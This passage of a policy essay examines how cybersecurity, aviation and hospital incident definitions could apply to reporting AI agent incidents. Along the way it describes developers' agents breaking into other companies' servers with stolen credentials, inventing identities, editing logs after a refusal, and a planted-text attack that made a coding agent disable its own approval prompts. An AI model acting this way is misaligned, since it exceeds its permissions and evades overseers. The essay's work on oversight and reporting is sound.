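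The criterion about access comes closest to covering the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but the word "malicious" may not fit them. An agent that enters a company's servers to finish a test may not intend to harm the company. However, the criterion requires only a suspicion of malice, and a defender who sees stolen credentials and unfamiliar commands has good reason to suspect it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. A defender would have less reason to suspect malice if the developer had already explained that the break-in was an accident.

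#### The victim has to report

Both laws require the organisation that suffers the incident to report it, whereas the AI laws in California and Europe require the developer to do so. If an agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital may have to report it under NIS2, while the agent's developer may have to report only damage to its own systems.

Victims can report an incident only if they know it happened. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing. If a 72-hour deadline began when the victim believed an incident had occurred, theirs would have started when Anthropic contacted them. For the organisation that Opus 4.6 entered in January, that would have been more than six months after the intrusion. Cybersecurity law therefore can't replace a duty on the developer, which holds the agent's transcripts and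 is often the only party that can find the event.

### When a flaw is a vulnerability

An incident report records something that happened, while a vulnerability report describes a weakness that may exist in a product for years before anyone exploits it. Software makers receive many vulnerability reports and have to decide which need urgent fixes.

Under its published criteria for Windows, Microsoft intends to fix a flaw in supported versions, where commercially reasonable, if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. If the flaw doesn't meet both conditions, Microsoft will normally consider fixing it only in a later version of Windows.

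A security boundary, as Microsoft uses the term, separates code and data that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten. One separates ordinary programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and another separates one user's data from another's. The list also includes the AppContainer sandbox, which restricts what an application can access, and the separation between virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one physical machine. A component not on the list is not a boundary unless Microsoft explicitly says so.

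Ordinary Windows Server containers share a kernel with the host machine, and Microsoft does not consider them a strong enough barrier between hostile users. It recommends Hyper-V isolated containers for that purpose. An agent that escaped a Hyper-V isolated container would have crossed a declared boundary, but one that escaped an ordinary container might have crossed none unless it also reached the kernel or another user's data, even if the operator meant to confine both agents equally.

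#### Protective features and permission prompts

Microsoft treats some security features the same way as boundaries. It calls others defence in depth, meaning that they make an attack harder but cannot reliably stop it. One of these is User Account Control, the Windows prompt for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. By default, Microsoft does not fix ways to bypass it, though it may do so in a later version.

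The reasoning is that such a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because an attacker would first have to exploit some other flaw, or trick the user, to get onto the machine. That makes sense for outside attackers, but an agent can skip this step because its user has already installed it, given it access to files and perhaps let it run commands. Coding agents also rely on similar prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. For an agent with wide access, that prompt may be the only safeguard against a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database.

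Microsoft did treat one bypass of an approval prompt as a vulnerability. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger and others reported that planted text could lead GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to turn off its own requests for approval and then run commands on the user's computer. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53773 and released a fix that August. It probably treated this flaw differently from User Account Control bypasses because an outsider's text could cause code to run without any other flaw.

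In January 2026 the news site BleepingComputer reported that John Russell, a security engineer, had told Microsoft about four problems in its Copilot assistant. One let him run commands in the isolated Linux environment where the assistant does some of its work. Russell considered the problems vulnerabilities, but Microsoft closed the reports. The company told the site that a report may be out of scope if no security boundary was crossed, or if the effects stay within the requesting user's environment.

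This ruling is defensible as far as the sandbox is concerned. A sandbox lets code run without affecting anything outside it, so running commands there is not an escape. If Russell had reached another customer's files, the ruling should have been different. In both cases the test is where the effects ended up, which is a reasonable way to decide what to repair.

A software maker's list of security boundaries is a poor test for deciding what an operator should report. The list covers only the separations the maker is willing to defend, but an operator may have relied on a feature the maker never described as reliable. If an agent gets past a permission prompt and opens the payroll database, the maker can correctly say the product has no vulnerability, but the operator still has a containment failure.

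An incident can also occur without a reportable vulnerability. OpenAI's agents used a real flaw in the package server, but the open connection behind Anthropic's four break-ins was not a product flaw that anyone could patch or report. Counting vulnerabilities would therefore include the OpenAI case but miss the four break-ins.

Operators could still declare boundaries in advance, as Microsoft does. AISI had to work out after its tests which actions had been out of bounds, and a list would have made that unnecessary. But operators should not adopt Microsoft's rule that a Windows component is not a boundary unless the company has named it as one. That rule keeps Microsoft's commitments manageable. Applied to agents, it would have meant that inventing people on GitHub did not cross a boundary, because AISI had never named that limit.

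### Outsiders, insiders and agents

These definitions were written mostly with human attackers in mind. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of an incident, all involving "an attacker". According to Mascellino, organisations using the reporting form that CISA introduced in November 2026 state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Verizon includes an appendix on autonomous AI by the US Secret Service, but it covers agents as a new kind of cybercriminal, not a developer's own agents going where they were not meant to go.

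The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to put in a single category. From Hugging Face's perspective, an outsider hacked its servers, while from OpenAI's, a system it had created and given a login misused its access. An investigator looking for a responsible human might instead record an employee's error, because people had configured the sandbox and let the run continue. All three descriptions are accurate, so a database that allowed only one would omit part of what happened.

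A more serious objection is that the definitions are based on what happened to systems and data, and usually leave out what an event shows about whoever caused it. Suppose two agents each copy the same customer file. One followed an ambiguous instruction, while the other had its request refused, looked for a stolen password and edited its log afterwards. Both events are breaches of the same size. A security team could close both by changing the password and notifying the customer, and the second agent would go back to work.

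#### The insider reply

Security professionals can fairly reply that they have dealt for decades with trusted people who misuse valid access. Verizon classes this as privilege misuse. Among such breaches with a known motive, 60 per cent involved convenience and only 33 per cent involved money. In a typical case, an employee who wants to work from home emails company data to a personal account. The employee means no harm but knowingly breaks a rule to get the job done, which is close to what Anthropic calls recklessness in its models.

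These breaches are hard to spot as they happen because the person is using access that the employer granted. Verizon suggests reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they resign, a simple check that has caught numerous breaches. The equivalent for agents would be to review the transcripts after every risky test. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure.

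Rules for people with security clearances go further and focus mainly on conduct. Under the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Security Incident Procedure*, which applies to staff with US government clearances, the significance of an incident depends on "the intentions and attitudes" of the person responsible, not on whether information was actually compromised. The State Department's *Security Incident Program* (2025) is likewise meant both to identify failures to protect information and to assign responsibility for them.

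In the security clearance system, officials file a formal incident report when a concern may affect someone's eligibility for a clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Incident Reports Explained* (2026). Not every security issue leads to a report. When one is filed, a government reviewer considers the case. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer would report an event if it cast doubt on whether a model should keep its access, even if the event did no damage. The server takeover of 26 June would probably have met that standard.

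So computer security does have categories for conduct. The insider categories fit agents better than the outsider ones, and an organisation could start using them now, but they rest on two assumptions that hold for employees and not for AI models.

The first is that an investigator can fairly judge someone's intentions. A person with a clearance has had training in the rules and can answer questions about why they broke them. Anthropic's changing account of what its models had believed shows how much harder this is with AI.

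The second assumption is that the problem belongs to one individual. Verizon says contributors have found for years that a small group of employees commits many of the policy violations, so an employer can reduce the risk a good deal by dealing with a few people. Agents that run on the same model are much more alike than employees are. More than half of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Taking away one agent's login leaves hundreds of near-copies at work with the same tendencies. Restricting or retraining the model is closer to withdrawing an employee's clearance, but a security team that handles each agent's misconduct as a separate incident may never consider it.

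## Aviation: accidents, serious incidents and near misses

Under most cybersecurity laws, reporting near misses is voluntary. Aviation authorities investigate the most serious near misses much as they investigate crashes, and they have counted lesser ones for decades. Their records show that changing only the definition can change the count substantially. The records also include a 2025 collision near Washington that followed thousands of recorded close encounters.

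### The three grades in Annex 13

The international definitions are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), took effect on 28 November 2024. There are three grades of event:

- an accident, in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, the aircraft suffers major damage, or the aircraft goes missing
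- a serious incident, in which the circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident
- an incident, which is any other event in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety

Aviation defines an accident by the harm it causes and specifies which harms count. In the US, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* counts a broken leg as a serious injury but not a broken finger, and it does not count damage confined to one engine as substantial damage.

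A serious incident need not cause any harm. An earlier version of the annex, reproduced by Malta's investigators (BAAI) in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, described it as an incident in which "an accident nearly occurred" and noted that it differs from an accident only in its result. The margin between the two can be small. In August 2008, a commuter jet landing at Fresno, California, came within 15 feet of hitting a small aircraft that was still on the runway, according to *Aviation Safety*, Dillingham's (2008) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office.

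Investigators still have to decide when the probability of an accident was "high". Hong Kong's investigation authority, the AAIA, identifies the most credible way the event could have escalated and assesses how well the remaining defences would have stopped it. If few or no defences remained, the probability of an accident may have been high.

This method makes potential harm less speculative, because the assessor examines defences that existed instead of imagining different facts. An assessor using it would give a low rating to the failed request of 8 May at OpenAI, because the sandbox still confined the agent. The activity of 27 June would rate much higher, because OpenAI had few internal defences to keep the agents from reaching other companies.

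For AI agents, the method needs to account for the number of copies running. An investigator usually considers one flight, but a defence that would probably stop one agent may not stop hundreds of copies of it.

### Lists and distances

American rules reduce the need to estimate probabilities by listing the events that matter. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, of any accident and of any serious incident on the list. The list includes:

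- a fire in flight
- a malfunction or failure of the flight controls
- a required crew member too ill or injured to perform normal duties
- engine parts escaping other than through the exhaust
- damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays
- an airline's aircraft landing on or taking off from a taxiway or the wrong runway
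- an instruction from the collision avoidance system that the pilot had to follow to avert "a substantial risk of collision"

A pilot or mechanic can recognise most of these without estimating how close the aircraft came to crashing, because the drafters decided in advance that, for example, every fire in flight was serious enough to report. The last item requires the operator to decide whether the risk was substantial.

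The first notification is short, but the operator must file a full written report within ten days of an accident. For a listed incident, it must file one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve the flight recorders and other records. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be transcripts and server logs, which a developer might otherwise delete or overwrite while fixing the fault.

A list can include only events that somebody has thought of, and the government has amended this one several times since 1988. The list also deals with single events. Flying a helicopter 100 feet too high on a busy route is not on it, even if a fleet of helicopters does so every week.

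NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the definition of a near midair collision used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. A near midair collision is an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. An encounter that neither pilot noticed can therefore count, and so can a dangerous encounter at 600 feet if a pilot or crew member reports it. The FAA urges pilots to report these events but does not require them to.

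Any fixed distance misjudges some encounters. Two aircraft flying slowly in the same direction 490 feet apart may be safer than two approaching head-on at twice that distance. An automated FAA tool called ARIA therefore calculates a risk score from how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are closing. The score ranks encounters better than distance does, but pilots can't calculate it in the cockpit, and people still have to choose the score that triggers a staff review.

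### The FAA's new definition of a runway incursion

According to the FAA (2008), before October 2007 it counted an event as a runway incursion only if an aircraft was in potential conflict. If a vehicle strayed onto a runway with no aircraft nearby, the FAA called it a "surface incident". On 1 October 2007, the FAA replaced this test of potential harm with ICAO's boundary-based definition, which counts any aircraft, vehicle or person that is wrongly on the protected area of a runway.

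The table combines Dillingham's figures with those in the FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009). An incursion is serious if aircraft narrowly avoided a collision or there was a significant potential for one.

| Period | Old definition | ICAO definition | Serious incursions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2007 | 370 | 892 (estimate) | 24 |
| Fiscal 2008, first three quarters | 293 | 712 | 19 |
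| Fiscal 2008, full year | Not published | 1,009 | 25 |

The published totals for the two years rose from 370 to 1,009 incursions, mostly because the second total included events that the FAA had previously classified under another name. On the ICAO definition alone, incursions rose by 13 per cent. On the old definition, they rose by 7 per cent between the first three quarters of fiscal 2007 and the same period of 2008.

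The new definition multiplied the count by about 2.4 in both years. The US Department of Transportation had predicted in testimony that the total would triple, because the new definition "counts every single mistake made on the airport operational surface". The prediction was too high, but the department had warned Congress to expect an increase that did not mean runways had become more dangerous.

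The FAA could re-estimate earlier years, and so tell how much of the rise was real, only because it had kept records of surface incidents before they counted as incursions. It also graded incursions by severity and had tied its performance target to the serious ones, whose number did not change under the new definition. It therefore had little reason to resist a definition that made its total look much worse.

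The safety benefit of the extra reports is less clear. Of the 1,009 incursions in fiscal 2008, 984 either left ample time or distance to avoid a collision or had no immediate safety consequences. The FAA argued that more data would help it understand why incursions happen. An official of the controllers' union told Dillingham's office that less serious incursions also matter, and a human-factors expert agreed that they can lead to worse ones.

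That is plausible, but the total is a poor guide to the number of serious events. Between fiscal 2006 and 2007, runway incursions under the old definition rose from 330 to 370, while serious ones fell from 31 to 24. Reports of less serious incursions are probably most useful for showing how and where mistakes happen. A regulator that judged airports by their totals would learn much less from these reports and could discourage staff from filing them.

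### More errors, or more reports?

Between fiscal 2009 and 2010, the recorded number of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose by 53 per cent. The cause was much harder to establish than for the jump in a different count two years earlier. The FAA attributes most of these events either to a controller, as an "operational error", or to a pilot.

FAA Administrator Randolph Babbitt told senators that better recording and a more open safety culture were at least partly responsible for the rise in operational errors, according to AIN (2011), an aviation news service. In late 2009 the FAA had introduced confidential reporting and incentives for controllers to tell their supervisors about problems. Its voluntary programme for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), had produced more than 28,000 reports. The FAA did not count these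 reports as operational errors, so they could not have raised the total directly. Babbitt argued that the programme had made controllers more open in general.

The FAA was also introducing software that automatically detected losses of separation at airport towers and the radar facilities that handle approaches. Previously, counts of these losses there had depended heavily on staff reporting themselves or one another, and some staff had manipulated them. Federal investigators found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as no event at all.

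According to CAPA's *Air traffic controller errors increase by 53% in 2010* (2011), the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Calvin Scovel, said in May 2011 that the cause of the rise was unclear. He was not convinced that better reporting explained it. He pointed out that the FAA had put many inexperienced controllers in some of the country's most complex facilities. A quarter of controllers were in training by March 2011, up from 15 per cent in 2004.

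Both explanations could be partly right, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. If the FAA had recorded half of all errors in 2009 and just over three-quarters in 2010, the count would have risen by 53 per cent even if controllers made mistakes equally often in both years. The count would have risen by the same amount if the FAA had recorded a constant share of errors and controllers had made 53 per cent more of them.

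One way to test this is to look at the regional centres that control aircraft between airports, where the FAA had used automatic detection for many years. New software could not explain a rise there, although a change in culture still might. Results from the new software would also have helped, but AIN's *DOT Report* (2013) noted that the FAA had not yet published any.

The FAA could not correct this count as it had corrected the runway incursion count. It already had the missing runway incursions on file as surface incidents, but errors that nobody reported in 2009 left few records to count in 2011. AI developers who keep their agents' transcripts are better placed, because they can search old records with a new definition or a better monitor.

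### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known voluntary scheme in American aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA and NASA set up in 1976. The FAA sponsors it, but NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can also file reports.

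NASA's experts screen each report for hazards and alert the relevant organisations to anything critical. They then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, code the result and add it to a public database, which goes back to 1988. NASA also sends out safety notices and newsletters that airlines use in training.

Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using an ASRS report to take enforcement action against anyone, except for information about accidents or criminal offences. The FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere, such as a radar recording.

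ATSAP and a similar programme for airline employees protect people who report safety problems from discipline by their employers. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept each report. It rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and any breach of the rules must have been inadvertent and not grossly negligent. Protection therefore depends on the person's conduct, though a report can concern any safety problem. Some proposals would give AI developers a similar safe harbour.

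The number of ASRS reports cannot show how often something happens. A pilot has to notice the event, think it worth reporting and trust the system, and all three can change while flying stays equally safe. A publicity campaign, for example, could double the number of reports in a year. An airport may have few reports because it is safe, or because its pilots no longer expect reporting to achieve anything.

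The reports can describe a hazard in detail. In April 2024 an airline pilot approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received a collision warning for a helicopter about 300 feet below. Controllers had not mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot never saw it. In the report, the pilot called for better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters flying along the river.

### The collision near Washington

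Nine months later, on the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet on final approach to Reagan National collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach path, and closer if it flew further from the shore.

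Soon after the crash, a data-sharing programme run by the FAA and the aviation industry gave the NTSB a count of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. There were 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

The count falls sharply with tighter thresholds. The table compares radar counts with the number of close calls people reported near the airport. All figures come from the NTSB, with radar counts converted to yearly averages.

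| Source | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 17.9 |
| Radar: under 1,500 ft horizontally, 200 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 26 |
| Radar: under 600 ft horizontally, 400 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 65 |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile horizontally, 400 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 4,681 |

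All of these figures describe conflicts between helicopters and aeroplanes near one airport, but the highest is about 5,000 times the lowest. There was about one encounter within the widest radar threshold for every 62 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport, and about one within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically for every 11,000. None of the three radar thresholds matches the FAA's 500-foot guide for a near midair collision.

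Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot confirms seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for staying clear of it. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and went as planned, so it would be a mistake to call them all near misses. The radar data do not distinguish these encounters from the others. The NTSB concluded that relying so much on visual separation was itself an unacceptable risk.

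#### Why the records did not lead to action

The FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, so it could not easily compare airports or see whether the risk was growing. Before the crash, nobody routinely counted the close encounters in the radar data, so people recognized the 15,214 as a warning only afterward.

One reassuring measure that did allow comparison between airports was how often airliners' onboard systems told pilots to climb or descend to avoid a likely collision. Near Reagan National, this happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not issue these instructions below about 900 feet during a descent, because it would give too many false alarms. It therefore could not tell the crew to climb or descend at the height where the collision happened, and the rate left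 out earlier conflicts there. The system still gave milder traffic alerts at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them in the data that safety analysts used.

Human review also filtered out warnings. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the ARIA tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter under visual separation could comply with every rule and still be dangerous. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake when they let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June.

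Each organisation also had only part of the evidence. PSA Airlines could not see the FAA's radar analyses. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters and did not know that they routinely flew too high. Its near-miss system held 24 reports from more than five years, and none were from near the airport. In the 13 months before the crash, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the height limit at least once.

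The FAA had no procedure for telling helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off such alarms.

Some people had recognised the danger without these counts. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, whose members told the NTSB that it had formally proposed moving the route. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not find written records of the requests or of any replies.

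The controllers later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would collide. The FAA refused because it used "hotspot" only for places on the ground and the chart's specification did not allow for hotspots. It treated the request as a question about terminology and left the risk in place.

#### What a better definition could have changed

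The NTSB recommended that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. It also asked for a process to notify the parties involved promptly, while the relevant data still exist. The Army and the airlines could have learned from a published count that the conflicts were frequent, and the controllers could have cited the count when they asked for changes.

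The important signal is easier to find now than it was in 2024. Analysts looking for the next collision would have had many airports to consider, including more than a hundred with higher rates of collision-avoidance instructions. A single national threshold might also have flagged so many encounters at busy airports that reviewers dismissed them as normal, as they did with the 874.

But the FAA had been warned about this place. The NTSB found that the agency's air traffic organisation "was made aware of" the collision risk and had several chances to identify it. Some current and former staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one would speak to investigators only after retiring. On 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the stretch of route that its own controllers had first proposed moving in 2013. Even with a precise definition, a near-miss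 system needs someone who must answer such a proposal and has the authority to act on it.

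## Medicine: errors, near misses and harm

Hospitals ask staff to report mistakes that hurt a patient, and often those that nearly did. These near misses are hard to define, as they are in aviation. Medical organisations differ on whether a mistake that reached the patient can still count as one, so the number of near misses a hospital records depends on the definition it uses.

### Errors and adverse events

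PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a guide on the US government's patient-safety website, defines an error as a wrong action, or a failure to do the right thing, that leads to a bad outcome or could well have done so. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying disease. It is preventable if it resulted from an error or from a failure to apply an accepted method of prevention.

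An adverse event can happen without a mistake. In one of PSNet's examples, a patient had a stroke during a scan of the heart's arteries. The stroke was an adverse event because the scan probably caused it, even though the doctors had good reason to do the scan and did it in the standard way.

*Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), by the inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG), covers hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In October 2018, 25 per cent of them were harmed by their care. Counting only preventable harm would have reduced the figure to 13 per cent.

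The narrower count is also less stable, because doctors keep learning to prevent more harm. PSNet gives the example of bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein. After researchers published a set of precautions, reviewers may have begun to judge all such infections preventable. The count of preventable harm would then have risen even if care had stayed the same.

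### Whether the error reached the patient

PSNet describes a near miss as "indistinguishable from a preventable adverse event except for the outcome". In its example, a nurse gives one patient's pills to another, who notices the mistake and does not take them. The error goes further in an example from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, where a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin but has no reaction. Both are near misses under PSNet's broad definition.

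Narrower definitions of "near miss" exclude the penicillin case. The US Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) would class it as a "no-harm event" and keeps "near miss" for events that did not reach the patient. The federal agency AHRQ does much the same in its Common Formats, a set of standard definitions for reporting, although it also publishes PSNet, which uses the broader definition.

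Some cases are hard to classify even with a definition. Wu (2011), in *Near Miss with Bedside Medications*, describes a man who went home with a syringe that emergency department staff had left by his bed. It contained atropine, a drug that speeds up the heart, but he mistook it for his blood thinner and tried to inject it. The syringe had no needle, so the drug squirted over his stomach. Wu calls this a near miss. Applying AHRQ's definition would require deciding whether a drug on the patient's skin had "reached" him.

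When an AI agent opens a payroll database against instructions but changes nothing, the error, like the penicillin, has got through without doing harm. If a regulator asked companies to report near misses without saying which meaning it intended, some would report this event and others would not.

The difference also makes published figures hard to compare. According to Wu, Pennsylvania's reporting system collected more than 200,000 reports a year, and 97 per cent of them were close calls, Wu's term for any error that does no harm. Mueller, in *What is Near-Miss Reporting?*, describes more than 5 million reports held by ECRI and ISMP, two American patient-safety organisations. Only 15 per cent of those were labelled "near miss", while two thirds concerned events that reached the patient. Some of those events presumably did no harm, so Wu would have called them close calls.

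Hospital staff also have their own working definitions. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study, a nurse had been told that picking up the wrong bag of fluid and putting it back was a near miss. The nurse said "we would drown in paperwork" if staff reported every such slip. Another interviewee said that when a doctor writes an order in the wrong patient's chart, nurses phone the doctor to correct it and do not consider it a near miss if they had a chance to fix it. The Betsy Lehman Center, however, uses almost the same event, a nurse noticing an order in the wrong chart, as an example of a near miss.

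### The NCC MERP index

One way around the disagreement is to record how far an error got and choose the label later. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) publishes an index for doing this. The current version has nine categories (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | What happened | Reached the patient? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | No | None |
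| B | An error that stopped short of the patient | No | None |
| C | An error that reached the patient | Yes | None |
| D | An error after which staff had to monitor the patient or step in to rule out harm | Yes | None |
| E | An error that may have contributed to harm needing treatment | Yes | Temporary |
| F | An error that may have led to a hospital stay or a longer one | Yes | Temporary |
| G | An error that may have contributed to lasting harm | Yes | Permanent |
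| H | An error after which the patient needed treatment to stay alive | Yes | Life-threatening |
| I | An error that may have contributed to a death | Yes | Death |

Researchers differ on which categories of this scale count as near misses. HHS OIG describes categories A to D as near misses. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, uses the term only for A and B and calls C and D no-harm incidents. An analyst can convert one count into the other if a hospital has recorded the letters, but hospitals that recorded only "near miss" would have to reread their files.

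According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, the World Health Organization's classification does not let users separate incidents that carried no risk from those that did no harm only because someone intervened.

The boundary between categories D and E depends on what counts as harm. In an earlier revision, NCC MERP broadened its definition of harm to include pain and changed the harmful categories to include errors that "may have contributed to" harm. An error that caused only pain could then move from a harmless category to a harmful one.

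The index also leaves out potential harm. A tenfold overdose and a duplicate vitamin tablet are both category B errors if a nurse catches them at the bedside. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* proposes recording a separate score for what could have happened if nobody had intercepted the error, along with how the event came to light, including by chance. For an AI agent, that would distinguish a request that a working barrier blocked from one that failed because a server happened to be offline.

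### England's Never Events

Much of this judgement is unnecessary for a short list of events that hospitals must always record. In England's National Health Service (NHS), these are called Never Events and include surgery on the wrong part of the body. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines them as "wholly preventable" incidents because national guidance provides "strong systemic protective barriers" that every provider should have in place. The definition depends on the barrier that should have stopped the incident and does not mention harm.

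Staff seem to find the list fairly easy to apply. According to provisional figures in Higgs LLP's *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?*, providers reported 416 apparent Never Events from April 2025 to March 2026, and 403 met the criteria. This suggests that few reports were mistaken, though the figures don't include Never Events that went unrecorded.

The dispute is about what belongs on the list. In February 2024, NHS England asked for views on four options:

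- keep the framework as it is
- abolish it
- limit the list to incidents for which strong barriers currently exist
- create a new system in which incidents need not be wholly preventable

Respondents largely agreed with the case for change, according to NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*. One argument for change used the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how well they control a hazard. A connector that physically cannot fit the wrong tube ranks well above a reminder to check the tube. If a reminder is the only protection against an incident, the incident can't realistically be called wholly preventable, because people sometimes forget.

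Of the last two options, limiting the list to incidents with strong barriers would make the label accurate, but could remove serious incidents because nobody has found a reliable way to stop them. Dropping "wholly preventable" would keep those incidents, but staff and officials would need another test for adding to the list. A list of reportable agent events would raise the same problem. If it covered only failures of reliable barriers, it would leave out the invented identities in AISI's tests.

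NHS England announced in September 2025 that it would explore a new approach to Never Events, according to its *Never Events framework consultation 2024*. Its patient safety director, Fowler, writes in *Evolving our approach to patient safety* that he wants staff to feel confident about reporting and resources to go where they can achieve the most. *Never Events policy and framework* states that providers must continue to record Never Events under the existing framework until a replacement is ready.

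Short lists of serious events leave out most harm. The National Quality Forum, an American membership organisation, keeps a comparable list of "serious reportable events", which several states use. In October 2008, fewer than 1 per cent of Medicare hospital patients experienced an event on the list, but 27 per cent suffered some harm from their care.

### How much harm hospitals' systems capture

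HHS OIG has twice measured the capture rate of hospitals' own reporting systems. Each time, nurses screened the medical records of a random sample of Medicare patients for signs of possible harm, such as a recorded fall, and doctors then read the full records of patients who might have been harmed. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured each event the doctors found. Like the radar data near Reagan National Airport, this method counts events without depending on anyone to file a report.

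The first results are in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The second study appeared in two parts in July 2025. The table combines its figures from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
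|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events doctors found | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals gave information on | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

#### Why staff did not report

According to the 2012 findings, all 189 hospitals that responded had a system meant to capture all patient harm, but those systems captured only 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. The missed events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

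Administrators at the hospitals told HHS OIG that staff had probably not seen 62 per cent of all the events as reportable. In some cases there was no obvious error, the harm was slight or the harm was an expected side effect. In others the problem was so common that staff had grown used to it. Another 25 per cent of events were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would do it. The administrators made these judgements two years later, so they are weaker evidence than interviews with the staff would have been.

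Even so, the pattern suggests that events went unreported more because of how staff defined a reportable event than because of laziness. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually reported, the capture rate would still have been only 38 per cent. They reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals often train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days. Administrators at all 34 hospitals where HHS OIG conducted interviews expected staff to report any harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events to report.

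#### The 2025 follow-up

In the second study, hospitals missed 49 per cent of harm events, down from 86 per cent in the first. HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent, so the true capture rate was between 35 and 51 per cent, and the improvement is less certain than the fall suggests.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). Neither method requires staff to file a report, so some of the increase may have come from hospitals looking for harm themselves. That is still progress, but it does not mean staff had become better at recognising a reportable event.

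TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the reasons hospitals miss patient harm events. Staff did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's underlying disease. A further 16 per cent were not normally reported because, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* explains, they did not meet the hospital's own criteria. Only 8 per cent were events that staff said their systems should have caught.

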